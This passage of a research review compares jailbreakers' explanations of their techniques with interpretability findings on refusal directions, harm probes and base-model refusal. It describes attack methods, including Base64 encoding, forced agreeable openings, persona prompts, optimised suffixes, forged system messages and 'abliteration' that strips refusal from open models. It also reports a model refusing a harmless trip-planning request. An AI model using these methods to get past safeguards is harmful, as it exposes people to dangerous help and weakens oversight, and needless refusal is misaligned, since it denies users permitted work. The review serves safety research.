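# Why Jailbreaks Work: Attackers' Explanations Compared with Evidence from Inside Language Models

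## Background: refusal, jailbreaks and how researchers look inside a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it would refuse if asked plainly. An attacker might set the request inside a story, put it into a cipher, or add a string of apparently meaningless characters. Attackers usually have some idea of why these inputs work. They may think the model has taken on a character, mistaken who is speaking, or failed to recognize what the request amounts to. These are folk theories, informal explanations that attackers reach by trial and error. Since 2024, researchers have also measured what happens inside models when they refuse and when refusal fails, so the folk theories can be compared with those measurements.

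Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, in which a model obeys text from a less trusted source, such as a web page, as if it came from a more trusted one. The two overlap in practice, and some measurements are relevant to both.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

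Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including one about poisons, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. In the second stage, developers train it on instructions paired with good answers and on ratings of its own replies, and they include harmful requests that the model should refuse. Researchers disagree about how much this second stage changes the underlying model.

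A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence. Software wraps each message in special tokens that mark its role, meaning the labelled source of the text: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning or its answer. Whatever the user asks, the same few tokens follow the request and open the model's turn. Much of the evidence about refusal comes from these tokens.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, usually dozens, and each layer updates the numbers by adding to them. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and another component that transforms each token's list separately. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a request is the first place where a hidden state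 can reflect the whole request. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state of the very last token in its input into probabilities for the next token. A refusal begins as a high probability on openers such as "Sorry" or "I".

### What the evidence can and cannot show

The easiest evidence to collect comes from a model's behaviour. A researcher sends two versions of a request that differ in one respect and counts how often the model refuses each. This behavioural comparison works on any model, including closed commercial ones, and can show, for example, that a fictional frame lowers refusal. It is a poor way to find out why, because competing explanations of what happens inside the model often predict the same refusal counts.

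The count of successful jailbreaks also depends on how replies are scored. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as producing the harmful answer. A common judge is a simple search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any reply without one as an answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, report an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that such a search had classed as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words that weren't on the list. The search can also count answers as refusals, since one model in the study often put "As an AI" in front of answers that did comply.

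A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. They run a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model, save the hidden states, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new requests, the hidden states carry information that separates the groups. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the information is really about harm.

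A probe's success on plain prompts is weak evidence that a model represents harm as anything more than vocabulary. Mishra and colleagues tested harm detectors on 15 open models, using a score that gives the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. On prompts like those in training, detectors that used hidden states scored at least 0.998, but a classifier that counted words and word pairs, without access to any model, scored 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers also tested 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmless instructions with one or two words swapped for violent-sounding ones. On these, a published detector called Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, fell to a median of 0.62. The word-counting classifier scored 0.75 and beat Latent Guard in every model. Linear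 probes with more training data scored 0.81, but a classifier that used a separate small model's numerical summary of the text did about as well.

An intervention changes hidden states or components during a run to test whether they cause a behaviour. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a request for the steps to build a bomb and, at some layer, replaces the hidden state with one from a run on the same sentence about a cake. If the reply now begins with "Here" instead of an apology, the original hidden state carried something the refusal depended on.

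Interventions give stronger evidence than probes. But showing that a change to some internal quantity can switch off refusal doesn't show that a particular jailbreak works by changing that quantity, so researchers also have to measure it during the jailbreak. Interventions also require access to the model's weights, so nearly everything known from them concerns open models, many of them small. Extending these findings to the largest commercial systems is an inference.

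An intervention may also change refusal just by disrupting the model, since a large enough push to its hidden states in any direction will change the output. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the experiment with a random direction of the same length. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports this test in eight models. Adding text to a prompt had raised refusal, and pushing hidden states back along each model's own refusal-related direction lowered it again by 0.09 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means certain refusal. Random directions of equal length moved refusal by at most 0.02. The experimenters also enlarged the random pushes until they disturbed the model's output on benign prompts as much as the real direction did. This required pushes 1.7 to 4.7 times as large, and they still affected refusal less than the real direction did.

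A related control keeps the hidden states but shuffles the labels before computing the direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that decline to answer questions about images, used both controls on 900 items. The random direction changed the refusal rate by −0.8 percentage points and the shuffled one by 0.0, with intervals of about two points either side. Even so, the random direction changed about 4% of items from answer to refusal and about 5% from refusal to answer. A few flipped replies, like those printed as examples in papers, therefore prove very little without the control.

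Researchers also need to test harmless requests, because a change that makes a model refuse every harmful request is unimpressive if the model also refuses harmless ones, such as requests for recipes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) pushed Gemma 2 9B along eleven refusal directions, using test sets on which it initially refused half the harmful and half the harmless prompts. For every direction, refusal rose to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones, so accuracy stayed at about 50%. If the test had included only harmful prompts, this would have looked like a safety improvement.

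### The refusal direction

The best-known result in this field comes from *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They started from the idea that many different signs of harm might feed into one bottleneck inside the model. If so, erasing whatever is at that bottleneck should block all refusals, and injecting it should make the model refuse any request.

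To find a candidate, they ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones and saved the hidden states near the end of each prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

Write u for the same direction scaled to length 1, that is, r divided by its length. To add the direction to a hidden state x, the researcher computes

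x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. To remove it, the researcher subtracts exactly as much of the direction as x contains:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

The term x · u is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. It measures how far x extends along u, and it is zero after removal.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have hidden states (4, 7) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 6), and two harmless prompts have (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful prompt has hidden state (10, 5), its extent along u is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Removal subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3), which has no component along u. Adding r to the harmless state (3, 1) gives (6, 5), the same as the hidden state of the second harmful prompt.

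The example also shows why removal has side effects. The average harmless state has a component of 2.8 along u, and removal sets this to zero too, so it also changes the model's states on harmless prompts.

In a real model, the researchers compute a candidate direction for each layer and several token positions, then keep the one that works best on a separate set of prompts. They usually remove it at every layer and every token, but add it at just one layer. Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. People soon used this method, under the name "abliteration", to permanently remove refusal from open models.

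The 2024 work also connected the direction to an actual jailbreak. An automated search can find strings of tokens with no evident meaning that defeat refusal when an attacker appends them to a request. In a small Qwen chat model, Arditi and colleagues measured how closely the final hidden states aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high on harmful requests and stayed high with a random suffix of the same length, but dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix. They traced part of the drop to the attention heads that contribute most to the direction. Those heads normally attend to the tokens of the request, but with the optimised suffix in place, their attention shifted towards the suffix. The analysis covered only one model and one suffix, so it shows one way a jailbreak can work but doesn't establish how jailbreaks work in general.

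### More directions, and smaller pieces

Later work has qualified the claim that refusal is "mediated by a single direction". The original method averaged over two groups of prompts, which yields exactly one direction per layer and position, so it could hardly have found several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead, starting with a random direction and adjusting it step by step until it met three conditions: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

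The third requirement reduced the side effects of removing the direction. Gemma 2 9B normally scores 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 52.8 with the difference-of-means direction removed and 56.7 with the optimised direction removed. Some of the damage in earlier experiments evidently came from removing a direction that contained more than refusal.

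They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models supported larger cones. One plausible reason is that larger models have larger hidden states, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

The five directions that define a cone could still reflect a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Removing one leaves the model's state along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers transform the altered state nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the model's alignment with the other unchanged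 at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test and still turned off refusal far more often than random vectors did, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original direction. The researchers also trained nonsense suffixes to suppress one of the new directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text alone can affect at least one mechanism that the 2024 method missed.

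Wollschläger and colleagues used the original direction to produce the sample refusals and sample harmful answers that served as the optimiser's targets throughout the search. They acknowledge that directions found using the same targets may be less distinct than they look.

Joad and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by applying the averaging method separately to eleven kinds of non-compliance, from crime and hate speech to incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. The resulting directions were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Adding any of them had the same effect on the refusal rate, but the style of refusal varied. One direction made the model talk about illegality, for example, while another made it tersely express confusion. The differences were clearer when directions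 were removed. On a pooled set of prompts that Gemma normally refused, removing any single category's direction turned at most 14% into non-refusals, while removing a direction built from all eleven categories turned 81%. Refusal seems to have a shared core and many specialised parts.

Yeo and colleagues tried to isolate those parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. They looked in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They called these refusal features, and called those that appeared in only some categories harm features.

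They then forced the harm features to negative values, which reduced the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. The probability that the reply would open with "I", as refusals in these models usually do, also dropped. As a control, they did the same to a random set of features a hundred times larger, and the refusal features fell by 5% and 19%. This suggests that representations of harmful content feed a more general refusal signal downstream. The labels need some caution because "harm" here means "specific to certain categories". The study also covers only two fairly small models.

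*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request lowers refusal across a range of models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the added instructions also shifted the model's internal geometry, and a refusal direction computed from plain prompts was not enough to restore refusal with those instructions present. Most jailbreaks surround a request with other material, so a direction measured on bare requests may be poorly suited to studying them.

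### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect the model's representation of the request as harmful, its coming refusal, or both. This distinction matters for the study of jailbreaks. If a disguise works by hiding the harm, the model never represents the request as harmful, but if it works some other way, the model might fully represent the harm and still not refuse.

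Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish how models encode harmfulness from how they encode refusal. They had noticed that chat models refuse far less without the special tokens that normally follow the user's request. The last token of the request already has access to everything the user wrote, so the model must do some further processing at the tokens after it.

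They compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last special token before the reply. At each position they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked whether harmful requests that the model accepted, and harmless requests that it refused, lay closer to the first cluster or the second. At the last token of the request, these exceptions grouped by content, so the accepted harmful requests lay near the refused harmful ones. They grouped by the model's behaviour at the last special token, where the accepted harmful requests lay near the accepted harmless ones.

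The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the first position, again as a difference of averages. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to the conference slides by Zhao and colleagues. But adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by steering alone. They also suggest another possible explanation for the clustering. The later position may also represent harmfulness, and the requests that don't fit the pattern may just be ones whose harmfulness the model misjudged.

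They addressed this with a "reply inversion" test. They appended a question to a request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The model normally gives a negative reply to a harmful request because it refuses, but in this test the correct reply is "Certainly". A direction that represents harm should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only triggers refusal-like wording should push it towards "No".

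| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed the answer in both rows. Pushing along the refusal direction produced "No" in both, even in the harmful row, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The harmful row is stronger evidence about the refusal direction because "No" was already the correct answer in the harmless row. There, the push may have done nothing, or it may have reinforced an answer the model was already going to give.

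A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Zhao and colleagues posted a summary, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing. A model that refused would decline to answer, the reader argued, so "refusal direction" may be the wrong name. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's function, which is to make tokens with a refusing sense more likely, and that what those tokens mean depends on context. They conceded that this might be shallower than a "true refusal", and expected mixed results if the prompt didn't require one of two words. That seems a fair reading. The test separates the two directions convincingly, but it doesn't establish whether these models have any general representation of declining.

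Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low for all the kinds of jailbreak they examined, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some, so in those cases the disguise hadn't hidden the harm. Yeo and colleagues' results support this in Llama but complicate it in Gemma. They compared disguised harmful requests that had succeeded with plainly worded versions that the model refused. In Llama, the disguise cut the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, it cut them by 73% and 49%, so much of the harm signal was lost too.

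Mishra and colleagues have since repeated the comparison of positions on 15 models with a sharper test. For pairs of models, they kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered, then tested whether each model's internal score followed its own behaviour. The statistic is 0 if the scores reflect only what the models have in common. It was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last special token, compared with 0.45 for a direct readout of the decision, the probability that the reply opens with a refusal word. In the special tokens, the link to behaviour was absent in the early layers and emerged roughly 40 to 50% of the way through the model. The difference between the two positions therefore looks solid. *HARC* (2026), a training method, builds on it by tying the two directions together, so that when a model represents a harmful request as harmful, it is more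 likely to refuse.

There is less support for another claim in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, that a model's internal representation of harmfulness is more robust than its refusals. They built a detector, Latent Guard, on that idea. Mishra and colleagues set the detector to raise as many false alarms on harmless reworded prompts as the models' own refusals did. When it read at the end of the request, it caught 23% of harmful prompts, while the models' refusals caught 32%. When it read at the last special token instead, it caught 44%, but there it was largely tracking the decision to refuse, including hedged refusals that the phrase search had missed. For some jailbreaks, there is good evidence that the model represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway, but this doesn't show that the harm signal stays reliable whenever refusal fails.

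## What attackers say about why their techniques work

Most attackers never see a model's hidden states, so they base their explanations only on prompts and replies. Between December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were getting language models to break their rules. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) records many of the interviewees' explanations. PLOS ONE published the final version in January 2025.

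The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them to suggest others. The participants included professors, artists, a penetration tester (someone who attacks computer systems with the owner's permission) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviewers also asked them to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

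The study uses grounded theory, a method for subjects that don't have settled concepts yet. Inie and colleagues labeled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels and built an account from the groups, rather than testing a hypothesis. They arrived at 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five families. Language strategies include encodings and imitated system commands. Rhetorical strategies include persuasion, distraction and escalation. The "possible worlds" family covers invented settings with different rules, and "fictionalizing" covers genres, stories and personas. The last family, "stratagems", includes asking for a new reply and asking the model how to get past a restriction.

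This method is good at finding a range of views but doesn't show how common each one was, and the researchers mostly avoid giving numbers. They also recruited people who shared their work openly, so the study leaves out anyone who attacks models in secret.

The names of the techniques come mostly from the attackers, but Inie and colleagues created the strategies and families, and they often had a choice about where to put a technique. For example, they file a well-known prompt that asks the model to play a dead grandmother telling bedtime stories under distraction, though it would fit just as well under role-play. They file "goal hijacking" under fiction, while the researchers who coined the term had treated it as a form of prompt injection. The classification is therefore not a list of causes, because filing the same technique differently would imply a different cause.

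### The alchemist mindset

Inie and colleagues say that attacking a model requires an "alchemist mindset", meaning a willingness to mix things and watch what happens without a theory of why. Participants called prompts spells and models demons, and one compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". Another described it as "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks", and thought this attitude stopped people from believing their own hype about the models. He rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does before they use it, and suggested a "pile of powders and potions" instead.

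So the mindset is partly a decision not to explain. Several interviewees offered explanations anyway.

The participants' most common metaphor was a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. One participant spoke of an "ethics layer" that developers had put on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had baked it in. The correction matters because it should be possible to remove a separate layer, but not something mixed into the rest of the model.

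Other explanations were about what the model attends to. One participant thought that a change of context made the model associate the situation with "this other set of priorities", so that it didn't catch the request. Another described finding a context in which the request looked harmless.

A third kind of explanation treated the model as a writer continuing a document. Someone had set up a model to screen prompts while playing Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and attackers got past it by continuing the story so that he died. The participant who described this said that, for a language model, the security check was "nothing more than a narrative". Another interviewee, who advised writing to models in careful, formal English, mentioned a related speculation that bad questions on the internet tend to get bad answers, and that a model trained on that text will continue the pattern.

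The participant who told the Yudkowsky story also described inserting characters that made the model "believe that the user input is over", so that it treated whatever followed as a new instruction. Someone else said the underlying weakness was that there was no way to tell a model which part of its input was untrusted and which part to obey.

Some interviewees borrowed techniques from human psychology. One started with a modest request and asked for more each time until the model talked about turning all matter into paper clips, an old thought experiment about AI risk. Another time, he told the model that he was trying to do the right thing. "Maybe it's reverse psychology," he said. "Anyway, it seems to have worked."

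Well-known attackers gave similar explanations three years later. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a late 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, features Pliny the Liberator, who became known for publishing jailbreaks of each new leading model, and his collaborator John V. According to the hosts' summary, the two attackers regard jailbreaking as "99% intuition and bonding with the model". The hosts also describe Pliny's prompts as introducing "steered chaos" that pulls models out of distribution, towards text unlike their training data. This second explanation, which is about statistics rather than a relationship, is close to an idea that academic researchers had proposed in 2023.

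### Two hypotheses from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) started from jailbreaks that people were sharing online and proposed two explanations for how a model's training could let these attacks succeed.

The first explanation was competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. Suppose the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it complies. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request.

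The second was mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read and answer requests in a form it never learned to refuse. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

The researchers tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main set had 32 harmful requests. They judged every reply by hand and counted it as a success if it addressed the harmful request, whatever its quality. For some attacks, they also tested a version with one part changed.

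| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Forced opening that signals agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Forced opening with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
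| Several methods combined | 94% | 81% |

These models are long out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on seven requests and the neutral one on two, so what the opening said mattered. But the numbers are small, and neither opening worked on Claude.

The Base64 results support mismatched generalization in one respect. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read Base64, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. The weakness appeared in the models that could read it, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the attack worked only because safety training didn't carry over to encoded requests, encoding the request alone should have worked nearly as well as encoding both the request and the reply. It worked on only three requests in GPT-4 and none in Claude. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model's partly written answer also influences whether it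 refuses, and a forced opening exploits the same property. Their best example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to depend partly on their other hypothesis, competing objectives.

Wei and colleagues supported their two hypotheses mainly by using them to design attacks that worked. This is good evidence that the hypotheses are useful to an attacker, but weaker evidence that they describe what happens inside the model, since someone with a different theory could have designed the same prompt. For example, someone who thinks models can be persuaded would also expect an agreeable opening to work better than a neutral one. The models were closed, so Wei and colleagues could not look inside them to decide between such explanations, and they acknowledged that they had only "indirect confirmation". Researchers have since tested both hypotheses inside open models.

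### What competitions have added

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has since run large public contests with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The models acted as agents with simulated tools for tasks such as shopping or looking up medical records. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent violate its policies.

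The organisers describe three of the most common strategies: forged system messages, text that imitates the model's reasoning, and fake session resets. Variants of the forged system message succeeded against every model and in every scenario. The organisers explain the imitated reasoning as an attempt to make the model "believe it has already evaluated and approved the action", and say that a fake reset can mislead models into believing their context has changed. The organisers are using the attackers' vocabulary here. The contest recorded only prompts and outcomes, so it can't show whether a model treats forged reasoning as its own or recognises it as the user's and complies anyway.

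A later contest covered only prompt injections, which attackers placed in material such as emails, code and web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, reports that contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which the researchers suggest points to fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This is evidence that the models share some weakness, but it doesn't show what that weakness is. The researchers also note that contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to others, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

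*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to sort attacks by mechanism, and it draws on a much smaller challenge. In it, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva 7B, a small Italian model. The researchers collected 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and labelled them by hand using seven families that they call "mechanism-oriented".

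| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (false premises, harmful examples or gradual escalation in the conversation) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation (claims of special authority) | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
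| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The families describe features of the prompts, and the researchers measured nothing inside the model. "Cognitive overload" is a theory about why a long or confusing prompt works, but the annotators could see only that the prompt was long or confusing. The success rates are also hard to compare because most conversations received several labels, so one success could count towards several families. One task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a 48% success rate and skewed the overall results.

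Experienced attackers use ciphers more often than students do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks, most of them from red-teamers (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) with experience against deployed safeguards. Nineteen of these jailbreaks use ciphers, while only about a tenth of the student conversations involved any encoding or obfuscation. Much of this difference may come from the models they attacked. A small model may not decode a cipher well enough to answer, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed with Base64.

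### Six folk theories and their predictions

Most of these explanations fit into six folk theories. Researchers can compare each theory with evidence from inside models only if it predicts something they can measure.

| Folk theory | What should happen inside the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is a thin layer | Refusal depends on a small, separable part of the model. Disabling that part brings out harmful answers and leaves other abilities intact. | Switching off refusal also damages much of what the model can do. |
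| The model becomes someone else | The persona moves hidden states towards those typical of the character, and this lowers refusal. Reversing the move restores it. | Refusal falls just as far with a prompt of similar length and structure but no character. |
| Two drives compete | The model represents the harm and begins to produce a refusal signal, while other components push it to follow the instruction or continue the text. Weakening those components restores refusal. | No refusal signal appears at any layer, so the other push has nothing to overcome. |
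| The model mistakes who is speaking | Hidden states for forged text resemble those for text that really has the imitated role. The closer the resemblance, the more often the attack works. | Hidden states still mark the text as the user's, and the model obeys it anyway. |
| The request is hidden from the model | The model understands the request well enough to answer it, but its hidden states score low on the harmfulness direction. | The harmfulness score stays high and the model answers. |
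| The model is talked round or worn down | The harmfulness signal (if talked round) or the refusal signal (if worn down) falls step by step as the argument or conversation goes on. | Neutral text of the same length has the same effect. |

None of the attackers explained their techniques in these terms, and some might reject this restatement. Someone who says that a model "believes" a forged message may only mean that it acts as if the message were real. That weaker claim is true of almost every successful attack, so it explains very little.

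More than one of the theories can also be true at once. A single prompt could use a persona to shift the model's hidden states and a forced opening to make two drives compete. Some measurements barely distinguish the theories. A low refusal signal, for example, fits all six, since nearly any successful jailbreak has to prevent refusal. The harmfulness signal is more informative, because it should be low if the request is hidden from the model and high if two drives compete.

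### Why success is weak evidence about cause

Luck can make a useless change to a prompt look like a working technique. In the student challenge, 6.4% of conversations without any technique succeeded. Suppose a model fails at that rate and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, each with a change that has no effect. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.936²⁰, or about 73%, and the attacker will naturally credit the change in the successful prompt. Models also vary their replies to identical prompts, and Inie and colleagues list asking for another reply as a technique.

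Even when a prompt works reliably, its author may be wrong about which part makes it work. The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Its users think of it as a persona, and Inie and colleagues classify it as role-play. Wei and colleagues instead emphasize its dense instructions and its requirement that replies begin with the character's name, and they count both as competing objectives. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it as a mixture of fiction and goal conflict. DAN is also long, and *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that neutral instructions alone can reduce refusal. To learn which part mattered, an attacker would have to remove the parts one at a time and test each version many times.

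Few attackers have a reason to test why their techniques work. The organisers of the 2025 agent contest divided $171,800 among contestants according to how many attacks succeeded and how quickly, and explanations earned nothing. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies. One participant did write his own system prompt containing an answer the model was supposed to withhold, which let him check whether an attack had really extracted it but not why the attack had worked.

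It is also hard to tell why a jailbreak worked by reading the conversation afterwards. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 successful jailbreak conversations without the final reply and asked which techniques were likely to make the model comply. On average, GPT-5 named only 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when given the full classification. The annotators could also be wrong, since they too were inferring causes from text.

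Failed attacks are also ambiguous, because developers keep changing the models. Every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude v1.3 failed, and Claude refused even a harmless request in the same role-play frame. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. An attacker who saw only the refusals might conclude that personas don't affect models, but this model had probably learned to refuse that kind of prompt.

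Attackers can still be skilled. One interviewee said he could make "snap judgments about what techniques will work", and in the 2026 contest a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. But Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so the overall success rate stayed about the same throughout. That rate might have risen if contestants had been working out why their attacks succeeded. This evidence is only suggestive, because contestants could switch models and scenarios at any time.

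## Is safety training a thin layer over a willing model?

Some people see safety training as a thin layer over an unrestricted model that would answer anything if the layer were removed. How easily people "abliterate" open models seems to support this view.

The belief combines the claims that a model has no tendency to refuse until safety training gives it one, that refusal depends on a few components, and that refusal controls only the first few words of a reply. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. For example, a tendency to refuse could come from pretraining and still affect only the opening words.

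### Refusal before safety training

Researchers can test whether refusal first appears during safety training by studying base models, which have been pretrained but not safety-trained. A base model only continues documents, so researchers write the request as a transcript of a user talking to an assistant and let the model write the assistant's reply.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. The low rate on harmless requests shows that the base models weren't refusing at random.

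The base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, many of which appear in web text from after November 2022. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Kissane and colleagues found that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base model already had, but they treat LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, as a counterexample. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, they acknowledged that they knew less about the training data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. They also reported that Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection older than ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, though it "often just outputs nonsense". So a model can learn some refusal from ordinary human writing, but chatbot text may account for much of the 48%.

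Developers can also deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of dialogues, made from harmful web pages, in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, this reduced attack success on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second version. Early refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The same paper reports that SafeLM, a model from the safety pretraining project, declined to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate".

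Measurements inside base models also suggest that safety training builds on a distinction these models already make between harmful and harmless prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that base models' hidden states align with the refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) examines individual neurons that control refusal in chat models. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, one such neuron already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, but it fired on the harmful words themselves. In the chat version, it fired on the special tokens just before the reply. Safety training seems to have changed where in the input the neuron fires more than what it responds to.

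Neither result shows that base models are disposed to refuse. A model must represent harmful topics to predict text about them, and these signals may reflect little more than that. If so, safety training could have connected an existing representation of harm to a new behaviour.

### Does the SafeEvo method find a circuit or create one?

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeEvo* that base models refused some harmful requests before safety training. In their tests, Llama 3 8B refused 48% of a set of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. They then searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of components that can produce refusals without the rest of the model.

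They searched among neurons in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the components that transform each token's hidden state separately. They gave each of more than a million neurons an on/off switch and froze the model's weights, so that only the switches could change. An optimiser then adjusted the switches to make this total as small as possible:

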